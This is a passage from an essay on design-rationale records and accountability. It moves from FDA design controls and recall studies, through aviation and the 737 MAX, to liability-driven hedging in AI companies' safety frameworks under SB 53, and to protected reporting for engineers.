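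The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced design controls for medical devices in 1997. Manufacturers had to keep a *design history file* showing that they had developed the device according to an approved plan. They also had to hold formal design reviews, including at least one person not directly responsible for the stage under review, and record the date and attendees. In February 2026 the FDA adopted the terms of an international standard, which calls the equivalent a design and development file. Such a file can be complete without recording any rejected options, because its main purpose is to show that the team followed its process.

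It is hard to say how much these records improved quality. The FDA justified its rule with a study of recalls from 1983 to 1989, in which about 44% of the quality problems came from the design and might have been prevented by adequate controls. The study shows why the agency wanted better design work, but not whether keeping a design file leads to it. The rule applied to nearly the whole industry at once, so researchers had no similar group of exempt manufacturers for comparison.

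A later FDA analysis of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the product's release had introduced the fault, so a design record that nobody reopened would have been of little use.

Aviation's strong safety record can't be credited to written design rationale alone, because aviation software also goes through extensive testing and independent checks, and it changes slowly. The 737 MAX shows why written rationale shouldn't get too much credit. Boeing had documented its assumptions about pilots, but the regulator did not see the important ones in time to challenge them.

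### Defensive records

Horner and Atwood described designers who leave out reasons that might count against them, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a company the same motive. The word "None" beside A3 in the support agent's record helps an auditor, but the lawyer of a customer whose address leaked could use it as proof that the retailer knew it had not checked. A cautious legal department might change the entry to "assessed in line with company policy", which would be useless to both the auditor and the lawyer.

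SB 53 could encourage companies to promise less, because they would then have less to violate. Stelling and colleagues already found plenty of cautious wording, including "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber evaluations. The removal happened before SB 53 became law, so fear of its fines can't explain it, and companies evidently have other reasons to avoid firm commitments.

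Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but reply that the frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability. That is a fair answer to a company that wants credit for a promise without being bound by it. The argument is weaker for engineers' working notes, because liability might discourage engineers from writing down their doubts.

Protected reporting is a better answer for her. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules. The policy bars retaliation, and employees can now ask informally about a possible breach before deciding whether to report it. SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious risks. These protections do not keep her notes out of court.

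In American aviation, pilots and others can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. Courts cannot admit the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can write more freely about causes. The manufacturer's own design documents have no such protection, so similar rules would not remove the problem for the retailer's record.

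The form of the record can also help, because test results are hard to word defensively. The statement "An engineer tried two outside addresses on 3 March and both attempts failed" is either true or false, and anyone can see how little it covers. If every assumption needs a dated test or the word "None", a team can't hide an untested one behind a vague assurance without breaking the format. Where a law requires the record, leaving the row out may itself be a breach. The retailer could instead test A3 before its lawyers read the file.
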